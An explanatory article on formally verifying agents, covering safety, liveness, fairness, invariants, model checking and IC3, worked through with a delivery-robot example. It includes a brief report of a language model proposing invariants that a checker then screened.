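# Proving that AI agents are safe, reach their goals and treat every task fairly, and what such proofs depend on

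## What does it take to prove something about an AI agent?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Katoen (2007), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a university course on the subject, dates the mathematical approach to program correctness to Alan Turing in 1949, and the first automatic methods for programs with several parts running at once to 1981. Engineers mostly apply formal verification to hardware, communication protocols and software, but it can also apply to agents, which are systems that act, such as a robot, a trading program or a thermostat. An agent is harder to verify than a program that reads an input, prints an answer and stops, because each of the agent's actions changes the situation it has to deal with next.

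In *Designing Agents*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth (2023) list four things that a designer may be able to prove about an agent: that it can reach a goal, that it stays out of situations that are bad for it (safety), that it does not get stuck (liveness), and that it eventually gets to every task it ought to do (fairness, which in this field does not mean the equal treatment of social groups). They warn that "the proof is only as good as the model."

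In all four cases the designer does the proving, and the agent need not be able to reason at all. Poole and Mackworth separate the knowledge in the agent from the knowledge in its designer's mind. Their extreme case is the thermostat. Getting one to switch at the right temperatures may take real work, but the finished device hardly computes anything. Another of their examples is a painting robot in a car factory that senses a part in position and then runs through a fixed series of movements. Mackworth and Zhang (2003), in *A Formal Approach to Agent Design*, point out that much of the theorem-proving may likewise sit "outside the agent, in the mind of the designer", whereas an older tradition in AI assumed that such reasoning happened only inside the agent. The drawback of leaving the reasoning to the designer is that if the factory starts sending a different part down the line, the robot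 will not detect that its designer's premises are no longer true.

### A delivery robot

Poole and Mackworth's *Prototypical Applications* describes a robot that carries parcels around a laboratory with doors it can only push and a hazardous stairway. A simpler version is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Four places lie in a row: a stairwell, office A, a mail room and office B. A door between the mail room and office B opens and closes by itself. Parcels for the two offices can arrive in the mail room at any time. In one step the robot can move one place, pick up a parcel, put one down or wait, and it can carry only one parcel at a time. The bad event is a fall, which happens if the robot enters the stairwell.

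The robot is the agent. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, divide an agent into a body, which has the sensors and motors, and a controller, which receives readings from the body and sends it commands. A command can depend only on what the agent has sensed so far. The environment is everything the controller does not directly control, including the floor plan, the door and the people who send parcels.

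A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, at whatever level of detail the designer has chosen. Here five facts will do: where the robot is (four possibilities), what it is carrying (nothing, a parcel for A or a parcel for B), whether the door is open, whether any parcel for A is waiting, and whether any parcel for B is waiting. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 states. A trace is one complete possible history, written as a sequence of states. One trace might begin like this:

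| Step | Robot | Carrying | Door | Waiting for A | Waiting for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mail room | nothing | shut | no | yes |
| 1 | mail room | parcel for B | shut | no | no |
| 2 | mail room | parcel for B | open | yes | no |
| 3 | office B | parcel for B | shut | yes | no |
| 4 | office B | nothing | shut | yes | no |

The robot picks up a parcel, waits for the door, goes through and makes its delivery, while the door closes behind it and a new parcel arrives for office A. The trace then continues forever. By convention, if everything stops, the last state keeps repeating.

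A model here is a mathematical description of the agent, the environment and how each affects the other, not a language model. The robot's model consists of the possible starting states and, for each state, a list of the states that may come next. The list usually has several entries, because the door may or may not move and parcels may or may not arrive. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, recommends assuming as little as possible about the environment, so the model should allow it to behave in many different ways. Every model also leaves things out. Lamport gives the example of astronomers treating a planet as a single point with mass, which is sometimes good enough for steering a spacecraft but useless for forecasting the planet's weather. The robot's model omits details such as its wheels and slippery floors.

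The remaining terms come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). A property is the set of traces that count as acceptable, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set. For example, "the robot never falls" is the set of all traces in which no state puts the robot in the stairwell. A specification is the collection of properties the designer requires, written in a formal language. In one common notation, "the robot never falls" is □¬*stairwell*, where □ means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not".

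With this in place, Poole and Mackworth's four headings turn into four questions about the robot:

- Goal achievement: once the robot has picked up a parcel for office B, will that parcel get there?
- Safety: can the robot ever enter the stairwell?
- Liveness: can the robot end up somewhere with nothing useful left that it could ever do, for instance in office B behind a door that has shut?
- Fairness: if parcels for office A keep coming, will a parcel for office B still get its turn?

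Three of these questions depend heavily on the door, but the one about the stairwell doesn't depend on it at all, because the stairwell is at the other end of the row. If the door never opens, no controller can deliver anything to office B.

### Model, specify, verify

Mackworth and Zhang hold that a designer can answer the question "Will the agent do the right thing?" by modelling the agent and its environment together at a suitable level of abstraction, specifying the properties the combined system must have, and verifying that the model has those properties.

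The word "together" is the important one. It is tempting to think that a designer who has the controller's full code has everything needed for a proof. But the controller's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs, by way of the world. What the robot senses at step 3 depends on where it went at step 2. In an earlier report, Zhang and Mackworth (1992), in *Will the Robot Do the Right Thing?*, wrote this down as three equations:

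x = P(u, y)
u = C(x, y)
y = E(x)

Here x is the history of the robot's body, u the history of the commands it receives and y the history of the environment. P describes how the body responds to commands and surroundings, C is the controller, and E describes how the environment responds to the body. Someone who knows C knows which commands would follow from any given x and y, but has to solve all three equations together to find out which x and y will actually occur. For example, the delivery robot's command "move one place towards the stairwell" is harmless in the mail room but fatal in office A, entirely because of the floor plan.

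Zhang and Mackworth give the example of a robot that has to cross a maze from west to east. Its controller is a handful of logic gates with one bit of memory. The robot goes east when nothing is in the way. When it meets a wall, it goes north along it, and if something blocks the way north, it turns and goes south. They proved that the robot will keep making progress eastwards for ever, provided that the obstacles are of bounded size. If it met a wall with no northern end, the same robot would travel north for ever, so the guarantee depends on the environment as well as the controller.

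A designer can still prove some things about a controller on its own, such as that it never issues the command to move towards the stairwell while its memory has office A as the robot's current place. Such a result is useful and often much easier to get. To draw a conclusion about falling, though, the designer must also assume that the memory matches the robot's real position and that the motors do what the controller commands. These assumptions concern the body and the environment, so the conclusion still depends on the rest of the system.

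The thermostat is simple enough to show all three steps. In Mackworth and Zhang's model, the room's temperature rises at a constant rate k while the furnace is on and falls at a constant rate m while it is off. The controller switches the furnace on when the room is more than C degrees below the desired temperature D, and off when it is more than C degrees above. The specification is that the temperature eventually comes within some tolerance ε of D and stays there.

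The verification takes a few lines if D is fixed. If the room is too cold by more than C, the furnace is on and the temperature is rising at rate k, so the shortfall shrinks to C in a finite time, however large it was at first. (With D at 20 degrees, C at half a degree and k at 2 degrees an hour, a room that starts at 14 degrees reaches 19.5 in two and three-quarter hours.) A room that is too hot cools in the same way. The temperature then stays in the band between D − C and D + C, because the furnace switches at either edge and the temperature turns back. If C is smaller than ε, the whole band is within tolerance and the specification holds; otherwise the temperature keeps reaching or passing the limit, and the specification fails. So the proof also gives the designer a rule for choosing C.

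Nothing inside the thermostat represents k, m or ε. They appear only in the designer's proof, which requires k to be positive. The proof does not apply on a night so cold that the room loses heat even with the furnace running. The specification was also a choice. Mackworth and Zhang also give a less demanding one that lets the temperature leave the tolerated range as long as it always returns, which might suit a house where people open the front door.

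### Proof and testing

Testing, the usual way to find out whether a machine works, can reveal faults but cannot establish that there are none, because any feasible set of tests leaves almost every case untried. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) gave the example of a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. One multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the device's structure instead of treating it as a closed box.

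Agents make the problem worse. At each step of the delivery robot's run, the door is open or shut, a parcel for A may or may not arrive, and the same goes for a parcel for B. That gives eight combinations per step and 8²⁰ possible sequences of outside events over twenty steps, which is more than a billion billion. A proof can succeed where a list of trials cannot because there are still only 96 states, and the proof can cover those states and the steps between them without going through the histories one at a time. There are also questions that no test can settle, even in principle. If the robot has stood at a shut door for an hour, we can't tell from that whether it will stand there forever.

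The untried cases can be easy to overlook. Katoen gives a program with three processes that share a number x. The first adds 1 if x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the third sets x to 0 if x is exactly 200. A model checker, a program that automatically searches the states a model can reach, found that x can fall to −1, even though it looks obvious that x stays between 0 and 200. The violation came 1,802 steps into a run. It happens when the second process checks x while x is 200, and the third resets x to 0 before the second subtracts. A test would expose this only if the processes happened to interleave in that way.

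How much this matters depends on the system. Lamport would be content with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the time, and thinks extensive testing can ensure this for many programs. The exceptions are programs whose behaviour depends on the order of independent events, because they may run correctly for years and then begin to fail after a small change to the machine they run on. An agent whose environment acts on its own schedule seems to be one of these exceptions.

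Industry experience gives some support to the claim that proof finds errors that tests miss. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that formal methods let Amazon's cloud business remove subtle design errors that testing would not have caught. For Firecracker, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, engineers proved key properties of the boundary between a customer's untrusted system and the host. These properties hold whatever the customer's system tries to do, which engineers could not have shown by trying a list of attacks.

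But although a test covers only a few traces and a proof covers every trace of the model, testing has the advantage of using the real system. A trial run of the delivery robot takes place on the actual floor with the actual wheels, so it includes conditions that the designer left out of the model or never thought of. Katoen calls testing an essential complement to model checking, and Brooker and Desai describe engineers at AWS comparing the logs of running systems with the formal specification to see whether the system they built behaves like the one they checked.

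### What a reader has to accept

A proof about an agent relates a mathematical model to a mathematical specification. A reader has to accept three things before using the proof to draw a conclusion about a real robot in a building.

The first is that the model fits the world. If a wheel slips and one command carries the robot two places instead of one, the robot can go from the mail room into the stairwell, even though the proof contains no mistake. AWS, which sells verified systems, tells its customers that its proofs still depend on assumptions about components, such as that compilers and processors are free of bugs, and about how the system relates to the model of its environment.

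The second is that the specification captures what people wanted. Poole and Mackworth imagine asking a robot to take all the trash to the garbage can. A robot that takes everything in the house there has satisfied the request as worded, and if it cannot tell trash from other objects, this may be the only way for it to guarantee success. Similarly, if a designer required only that the delivery robot be safe, a robot that never moves would be acceptable because it would never fall down the stairs. Engineers call checking that a system meets its specification verification, and checking that the system is what people wanted validation.

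The third is that the reasoning is correct. Proofs about real systems are long and full of tedious cases, and people make mistakes in them. Lamport, who spent decades proving algorithms correct, found that the usual way of writing mathematical proofs became unreliable as the algorithms grew, so he devised a more structured style to keep track of the details. A computer can take over much of the work, because a program can check a proof line by line if it is written out in full in a formal language. The program cannot check in the same way whether the model matches the building, or whether the specification matches what the people in the offices wanted, because neither the building nor their wishes are written in a formal language.

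## How do safety, liveness, fairness and goal achievement differ?

The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from the study of programs in which several processes run at once. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a way to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer (partial correctness) and that it eventually stops (termination). Lamport later recalled that few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to terminate, so he had to generalise both ideas. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), he described a safety property as one which states "that something will not happen" and a liveness property as one which states "that something must happen". In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), Owicki and Lamport noted that when an operating system terminates, it is said to have crashed. The owners of a delivery robot likewise want it to keep working.

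Lamport's descriptions work for clear cases but don't settle borderline ones. For example, a requirement that the robot deliver a parcel within ten steps can reasonably be read as forbidding lateness or as demanding a delivery.

### The 1985 definitions

Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise by considering what one can determine from a finite part of a trace. Let σ be a trace, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence of states, and β any infinite one. We write αβ for α followed by β.

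A property P is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a beginning that no continuation can repair:

for every σ ∉ P, there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

P is a liveness property if every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it:

for every α, there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

"The robot never enters the stairwell" is a safety property, because any trace that violates it has a first moment when the robot is in the stairwell, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. "The robot eventually delivers this parcel" is a liveness property, because a delivery can still follow any finite history without one.

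Under these definitions, a bad thing must happen at an identifiable moment, but a good thing need not. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples of liveness is a process making progress infinitely often, which no single event can accomplish.

The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that the robot could never produce. Suppose the robot is lying at the bottom of the stairs with the parcel. "The robot eventually delivers this parcel" is still satisfiable under the definition, because there is a sequence of states in which the robot is next in office B. The classification therefore depends only on the property, not on the robot or the building.

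Safety in this sense also has little to do with danger. Alpern and Schneider class "first come, first served" as a safety property, where the bad thing is serving a request while an earlier one is still waiting. If the parcels contain urgent medicine, never delivering them violates only a liveness property, but it may do far more harm than delivering them in the wrong order.

The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the set of all traces, which excludes nothing. If P is a liveness property, every finite history can be extended to a trace in P. If P is also a safety property, every trace outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a trace in P. So no trace can lie outside P.

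### The robot's requirements in temporal logic

The operator □ ("always") belongs to temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for describing the future. Another is ◇ ("eventually"), which Owicki and Lamport read as "now or sometime in the future". Each can be defined from the other using negation. For example, □p means the same as ¬◇¬p, because p always holds if it never fails. The combination □◇p means that at every moment p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often, while ◇□p means that from some moment on p always holds.

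The five facts in the robot's state don't tell one parcel from another. To write requirements about a particular parcel i, the designer has to add two more facts, *waiting*ᵢ (the parcel is in the mail room) and *delivered*ᵢ (the robot has put it down in the right office). Three of the robot's requirements are then:

- The robot is never in the stairwell: □¬*stairwell*
- The robot eventually delivers parcel i: ◇*delivered*ᵢ
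- The robot eventually delivers every parcel that waits: □(*waiting*ᵢ → ◇*delivered*ᵢ), for every i

The arrow means "if … then". The third requirement begins with "always", like the first, but it is a liveness property because, however many parcels have piled up, the history can continue with the robot delivering all of them and no more arriving. Tripakis (2019), in the lecture slides *Formal Specification*, also classifies the general pattern □(p → ◇q) as a liveness property, with the example that every request must eventually receive a response.

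Without the subscripts, a designer using the original five facts could only require that whenever some parcel for office B is waiting, some delivery to office B follows. A robot that always took the newest parcel from the pile would meet this requirement even if the parcel at the bottom stayed there for ever.

Safety and liveness requirements are of little use without each other. The robot that never moves is safe but useless. A specification made up of a single liveness property allows the robot to do anything in its first year, because every finite history has an acceptable continuation.

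### Splitting a property into two parts

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses a topology in which the safety properties are the closed sets and the liveness properties are the dense sets. We can also check the decomposition directly. Let P be any property.

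1. Let P̄ be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. All of P lies inside P̄. P̄ is a safety property, because a trace outside it has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every other trace with that beginning is outside P̄ too.
2. Let L consist of P together with all the traces outside P̄. To see that L is a liveness property, take any finite history. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, then all its continuations are outside P̄, and so they are in L.
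3. The only traces in L that are not in P are outside P̄. So a trace that is in both P̄ and L must be in P, and P = P̄ ∩ L.

The standard example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness is "until". The formula p U q means that q eventually holds and that p holds at every moment before then. A designer might require that the robot hold a parcel for office B until it is in office B, written *carrying* U *office B*. This is not a liveness property, because if the robot puts the parcel down in the mail room, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement. It is not a safety property either, because a robot that stands in the mail room for ever holding the parcel violates the requirement, even though at every moment it could still go on to satisfy it.

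Here P̄ is the requirement that the robot not let go of the parcel before it reaches office B, whether or not it ever gets there. Logicians call this "weak until". The set L from the proof is the requirement that at some moment the robot either is not carrying the parcel or is in office B. Alpern and Schneider, and Tripakis, use the simpler liveness property that the robot eventually reaches office B. Combining either one with P̄ gives the original requirement, so the split is not unique.

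Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, showed that a computer can split a property into its safety and liveness parts. They described the property by a finite machine that reads a trace state by state and accepts it if the machine passes through marked positions infinitely often. To get the safety part, one deletes every position from which the machine can no longer reach a marked one, then marks the rest. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, proved the general theorem in a different way and checked their proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

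The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. An invariant, a condition that every step preserves, is enough to prove a safety property. Proving a liveness property also requires something like a ranking function, a number that keeps falling until the good thing happens.

The 1985 paper also shows that, as long as there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Combining liveness requirements can therefore produce something that is not a liveness requirement. For example, "the robot eventually settles in the mail room for good" and "the robot eventually settles in office B for good" are both liveness properties, since either remains possible after any finite history, but no trace satisfies both. The computer scientist Gordon Plotkin, whose topological idea underlies the proof, was unhappy with the definition of liveness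 for this reason. A designer who checks liveness requirements one at a time can't be sure that they are compatible.

### Deadlines and dead ends

Poole and Mackworth's *Designing Agents* gives "deliver parcels promptly when they arrive" as an example of a task stated only informally. The formula □(*waiting*ᵢ → ◇*delivered*ᵢ) does not capture "promptly", because a robot that took a century to deliver each parcel would satisfy it.

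Suppose the designer instead requires delivery within ten steps. By the 1985 definitions this is a safety property, even though it asks for something good to happen, because once ten steps have passed without a delivery, no continuation can satisfy it. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a fixed time "has many characteristics of safety", and attributed this to the implicit "liveliness" of time. In a model that counts steps, the deadline is bound to arrive. If the state instead contained a clock that could stop, a robot could meet the requirement "once the clock shows noon, the parcel is in office B" without delivering anything if the clock stopped at 11:59. The designer would have to assume separately that the clock keeps going.

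A deadline is a stronger requirement than "eventually", and sometimes it is too strong. Suppose the door always reopens but may stay shut for any length of time. A robot that waits beside it with a parcel and goes through as soon as it opens will deliver in every trace, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all traces. The ten-step requirement is then false of the model, and the designer can make it true only by assuming a limit on how long the door stays shut. Some timing requirements, such as keeping the average delivery time low, don't fit a yes-or-no classification. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends both concepts to properties that assign each trace a number.

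Authors disagree about whether never getting stuck is a safety or a liveness property. Poole and Mackworth call it liveness. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock under safety, and so do Owicki and Lamport, who define it as never entering "a state in which no further progress is possible".

Separating two ways of being stuck mostly resolves the disagreement. One is a dead end. For example, if the door locks for good once it has shut, a robot in office B can never leave. The designer can work out from the model which states are dead ends, and "never enter one of these states" is a safety property of the same form as "never enter the stairwell". The other is livelock, in which the robot stays busy without getting anywhere. It might walk up to the door, find it shut, go back to office A and start again, for ever. Every state on this route has a way out, so the robot never enters a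 dead end. The absence of livelock is a liveness property. Poole and Mackworth's phrase "avoid getting stuck somewhere" suggests the dead end, which a designer can rule out with the methods for safety.

The word "liveness" has had other meanings too. Lamport warned in a 1977 footnote that his terms "safety" and "liveness" were not equivalent to those in the theory of Petri nets, an older way of modelling systems with several parts. Alpern and Schneider noted in 1986 that Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck had counted "until" as a liveness property, although it contains a prohibition. A reader has to check the formula to know what a proof of "liveness" shows.

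### Fairness and reaching the goal

Under the formal definitions, fairness as Poole and Mackworth use the word is a kind of liveness property. It requires the robot to get round to everything it should do, written □(*waiting*ᵢ → ◇*delivered*ᵢ) for every parcel i. Alpern and Schneider call this property "guaranteed service".

Fairness is still worth listing as a separate requirement, because weaker liveness requirements are easy to mistake for it. For example, a robot may be required to make deliveries infinitely often. If parcels for office A never stop coming, the robot can meet this requirement by serving only office A and never delivering to office B. One remedy is to add a safety property, such as delivering parcels in order of arrival. If the robot also always makes another delivery while any parcel is waiting, a parcel with five others ahead of it will be the sixth delivered.

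(In the study of concurrent programs, "fairness" often means a premise instead of a requirement, for instance that the computer gives every process a chance to run. Premises of this sort do a lot of work in proofs of liveness.)

Goal achievement is the vaguest of the four terms. For a robot that has picked up a parcel for office B, it could refer to at least three things a designer might prove.

The weakest requirement is that the robot can deliver it, meaning that at least one trace of the model contains the delivery. In Alpern and Schneider's sense, a system has a property only if all its traces are acceptable, so this requirement is not a property. Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, call such a requirement an obligation: the system must be capable of certain behaviour, and it still meets the requirement if it gains other possible behaviours. They contrast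 obligations with prohibitions, which a system still meets if it loses behaviours. A robot that wandered about picking things up and putting them down at random would meet the obligation, so meeting it is of little use by itself.

A stronger claim is that the robot will deliver the parcel, written ◇*delivered*ᵢ. This has to hold in every trace. In the basic model it fails for every controller, because the door never opens in at least one trace.

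The claim that the robot will deliver the parcel with probability one falls between these. To prove it, the designer needs a model that gives the possible next states and their probabilities. Suppose a shut door opens at each step with probability one half, independently of what happened before. The chance that it stays shut for ten steps is 1 in 1,024, and the chance for n steps shrinks towards zero as n grows. A robot that waits for the door to open and then goes through will therefore deliver the parcel with probability one. The trace in which the door never opens is still in the model, but its probability is zero. Whether this counts as a guarantee depends on whether one believes the probabilities, and in particular the independence, which fails if someone has locked the door for the weekend.

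Designers often accept a probability of less than one. Poole and Mackworth describe a robot that might drop the trash or fail to pick it up, and suggest requiring the robot to be 80% sure that it has picked up three items.

### What a finite observation can settle

Everyone who watches a robot watches it for a finite time. It follows directly from the definitions that a finite observation can refute a safety property and can never refute a liveness property. Confirmation works differently. Amjad and colleagues study a version of temporal logic with three verdicts on a run that is still in progress: true whatever happens next, false whatever happens next, and unknown. For the robot the possibilities are:

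| Requirement | Kind | Can part of a run refute it? | Can part of a run confirm it for that run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the stairwell | safety | yes | no |
| Parcel i delivered within ten steps | safety | yes | yes |
| Parcel i eventually delivered | liveness | no | yes |
| Every waiting parcel eventually delivered | liveness | no | no |
| Parcel held until the robot is in office B | a mixture | yes, if the robot lets go too early | yes |

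The fourth requirement is the robot's fairness requirement, and someone watching for violations of it would never reach a verdict. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) proves that this is true of every liveness property that no finite observation can confirm. Many of the liveness properties that engineers commonly verify are of this kind.

A "yes" in the last column covers only that run. The designer wants to know about all the runs the robot could produce, and testing is less able to settle that. Torabi Dashti and Basin studied what a tester can learn by observing a system's behaviour without looking inside. They proved that finite tests can refute a requirement on traces exactly when it is a safety property, and can establish only trivial requirements, which every system meets. For a mixed requirement such as "until", tests can expose a breach of the safety part but not a breach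 of the liveness part alone.

Their argument goes further than Dijkstra's point that a multiplying circuit has too many pairs of inputs to test them all. Even when a system has only one input, tests can show that it does certain things but not that it does nothing else, because it may respond differently next time. To conclude that it does nothing else, the tester has to assume that the system always responds to the same input in the same way.

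So even if the robot has left a parcel for office B in the mail room for a month, the tester can't conclude that it has violated the requirement to deliver the parcel eventually. In practice people would send for a mechanic long before then, which suggests that they had a deadline in mind. Writing the deadline into the specification makes the requirement testable, but someone has to choose a number, and the robot may not always meet it.

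The other option is to use knowledge about how the system works, which can make more requirements refutable, as Torabi Dashti and Basin show. If the robot's 96 states included everything relevant, even the contents of its memory, and each state had only one possible successor, some state would have to recur within 96 steps. The robot would then repeat the same loop for ever. If the loop did not pass through office B, the tester could conclude at that point that no parcel would ever get there again. But the tester would have observed at most 96 steps, and would be relying entirely on the model to know that the loop never ends.

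## How is it proved that nothing bad will happen?

A safety proof has to cover every moment of every trace, but the usual method never looks at more than one step at a time. The designer finds an invariant, a condition on states that meets three requirements:

1. It holds in every starting state.
2. Every step preserves it. If it holds in one state, it holds in every state that can come next.
3. It excludes the bad states.

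The proof uses a condition that holds at the start, that no step can break, and that rules out every bad state. This condition holds in every state of every trace, so no trace can contain a bad state. Lamport credits Ed Ashcroft with introducing the idea in 1975 for programs with several processes. It looks obvious in retrospect, but Lamport recalls once thinking that such proofs would need induction on the number of processes.

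### Keeping the robot out of the stairwell

To apply this to the delivery robot, suppose its controller works as follows. The robot starts in the mail room with nothing in its hands, and picks up parcels only there. Office A is to the left of the mail room, and the stairwell is one place further left. The rule for office A is "while carrying a parcel for A, step left; hand it over on arrival". The handover happens in the same step as the arrival, whereas in the trace shown earlier, putting a parcel down took a step of its own. This difference will matter later. With a parcel for office B, the robot waits for the door, steps right and hands the parcel over in the same way. When it is empty-handed in an office, it heads back to the mail room.

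The safety property itself, "the robot is not in the stairwell", cannot serve as the invariant, because not every step preserves it. It holds at the start and excludes the bad states, but if the robot is in office A and still has a parcel for A, its rule makes it step left, and it falls into the stairwell.

The robot never gets into that state, so the property is true, but its holding at one step doesn't guarantee that it holds at the next. The designer can strengthen the property to "the robot is not in the stairwell, and it is not in office A with a parcel for A".

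This longer condition also holds at the start and excludes the bad states, and every step preserves it. The robot can enter the stairwell only by stepping left from office A, and it does that only if it has a parcel for A, which the condition rules out. The robot also can't end up in office A with a parcel for A, because it picks nothing up there and hands over any such parcel as it arrives.

The argument doesn't mention the door or the parcels that are waiting, so it covers every possible sequence of outside events.

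### Searching every state

A model checker can answer the same question without an invariant. It begins with the starting states, adds every state that can follow them, then every state that can follow those, and continues until it finds a bad state or runs out of new states. If the model has finitely many states, the search must end. If it ends without finding a bad state, the checker has visited every state the robot can reach, and the property holds. If it does find a bad state, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a trace that leads to that state.

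Suppose the designer had kept the rule about stepping left but forgotten to make the robot hand over the parcel as part of arriving. The checker would return a trace of three steps: the robot picks up a parcel for A, steps left into office A still holding the parcel, and steps left into the stairwell. This trace shows the designer where the mistake is, which a failed proof attempt may not.

To prevent one office from monopolising the robot, the designer might give the controller one bit of memory to record whose turn it is. This doubles the robot's 96 states to 192, which a computer can search instantly. With *n* offices and still only one door, there are *n* + 2 positions, 2ⁿ combinations of waiting parcels, *n* + 1 possible loads, 2 door states and *n* values for the turn, so the number of states is

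(*n* + 2) × 2ⁿ × (*n* + 1) × 2 × *n*.

For 20 offices this is about 19 billion states, which would take more than five hours to check at a million states a second. For 30 offices it is about 64 trillion, which would take two years. Most of the growth comes from the factor 2ⁿ, because each new office doubles the number of combinations of waiting parcels. Engineers call this problem state explosion.

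The proof by invariant barely gets longer. Suppose some of the offices lie between the stairwell and the mail room. The designer can use the condition "the robot is not in the stairwell, and if it has a parcel for an office on that side, it has not yet reached that office". The same short argument works for any number of offices.

For the temporal logic of □ and ◇, the standard model-checking algorithms take time proportional to the size of the model, multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the formula expressing the requirement. Most requirements are short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger problem.

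Symbolic methods help by handling many states at once. The formula "the robot is in the mail room" covers 48 states when there are two offices and about 880 million when there are twenty, but its length stays the same. A symbolic model checker stores sets of states as formulas, often as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams, and computes the successors of a whole set in one operation. Other tools use a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. In bounded model checking, the solver looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley calls this strong at finding counterexamples but incomplete in practice, since a violation may come just after the last step checked.

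None of these methods removes the problem entirely, because the formulas can become enormous too. Another remedy is to search a simpler, more abstract model.

### Finding an invariant

Every safe system has an invariant that proves it is safe, according to the University of Waterloo's *Unbounded Model Checking*. If no simpler invariant can be found, the set of reachable states will work, according to lecture slides from Stanford. Computing that set requires the exhaustive search that the designer hoped to avoid, but a simpler condition is often enough. The invariant above allows 128 of the delivery robot's 192 states, although the robot can reach at most 80. The proof still holds because no step leads from the extra states to one that the invariant excludes.

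Bradley gives a small example of how to look for such a condition. A program starts with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and at each step replaces *x* with *x* + 1 and *y* with *y* + *x*. The claim is that *y* is always at least 1. This is true but does not preserve itself, because from *x* = −1 and *y* = 1, the next value of *y* is 0. Bradley calls such a state a counterexample to induction. The program never reaches it, so it doesn't disprove the claim, but the designer can use it to find the missing fact, which is that *x* is never negative. That fact does preserve itself, and once the designer has proved it, the claim about *y* follows.

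The robot's invariant has the same structure. "Not in office A with a parcel for A" preserves itself, and it then helps prove "not in the stairwell". Sometimes the facts can't be proved one at a time like this. If Bradley's program replaced *x* with *x* + *y* instead, neither "*x* is at least 0" nor "*y* is at least 1" would preserve itself, but the two together would. According to *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), proofs of complex hardware properties often need extra facts of this kind, which a verification engineer can supply.

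Bradley's algorithm IC3 automates the search. It keeps a series of sets of states, where set number *i* contains every state that the system can reach within *i* steps, and possibly others. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It asks a solver whether any state in the latest set can lead to a bad state in one step.
2. If there is such a state, IC3 works backwards from it. If it gets back to a starting state, it has found a real violation.
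3. If it doesn't, IC3 looks for a general fact that rules the state out, and uses that fact to shrink the sets.
4. When no such state is left, it adds a new set and carries forward as many of the facts as it can. If two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an invariant.

For the robot, IC3 would start from "not in the stairwell" and find the state in which the robot is in office A with a parcel for A. No step leads to that state, so IC3 would rule it out, which is already enough to give the invariant.

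An invariant is an example of a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Even an unreliable source of certificates can be useful, because each one can be checked regardless of where it came from. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, used a language model as such a source for distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate their work. Finding invariants for these protocols often takes experts weeks or months.

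Cao and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a complete invariant for a protocol by which computers agree to commit or abort a transaction. They gave it a counterexample after each failure, and it made 44 attempts before time ran out. Many of the individual clauses were correct, but every attempt also included clauses that were too strong, and the counterexample didn't show which ones. The researchers then used IC3 to break up the task. The language model only had to suggest ways to exclude one state at a time, and a checker screened each suggestion. This took two calls to the model and 171 seconds. The combined method found invariants for all 29 protocols they tried. The search used a small, fixed number of computers, but a separate proof tool confirmed that each invariant works for any number.

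### Continuous motion

So far the robot has jumped from place to place. A real robot rolls, and between any two moments there are infinitely many others, so there is no "next state" for an invariant to hold in. Designers can use a barrier certificate instead. This is a function *B* that assigns a number to every state *s* and meets three conditions:

- *B*(*s*) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- *B*(*s*) > 0 in every bad state.
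- *B* never increases as the system moves. If the state changes at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *f*(*s*), this means that ∇*B*(*s*) · *f*(*s*) ≤ 0 for every *s*.

A number that starts at or below zero and never increases can't become positive, so the system never reaches a bad state. If people or gusts of wind can push the system, the third condition has to hold for every push the model allows. The third condition involves only the rate of change at each state, so the designer doesn't have to solve the equations of motion, which is often impossible.

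Suppose the robot is rolling towards the stairs at speed *v*, is a distance *x* from the edge, and brakes with constant deceleration *b*. Let *B* = *v*² − 2*bx*. If the robot is past the edge, *x* is negative and *B* is positive. While it brakes, *x* changes at the rate −*v* and *v* at the rate −*b*, so *B* changes at the rate 2*v*(−*b*) − 2*b*(−*v*) = 0. Once it has stopped, nothing changes. So if *B* ≤ 0 when the robot starts to brake, *B* never becomes positive and the robot stops in time. This condition holds when *x* is at least *v*²/(2*b*). At 1 metre per second with a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs one metre to stop.

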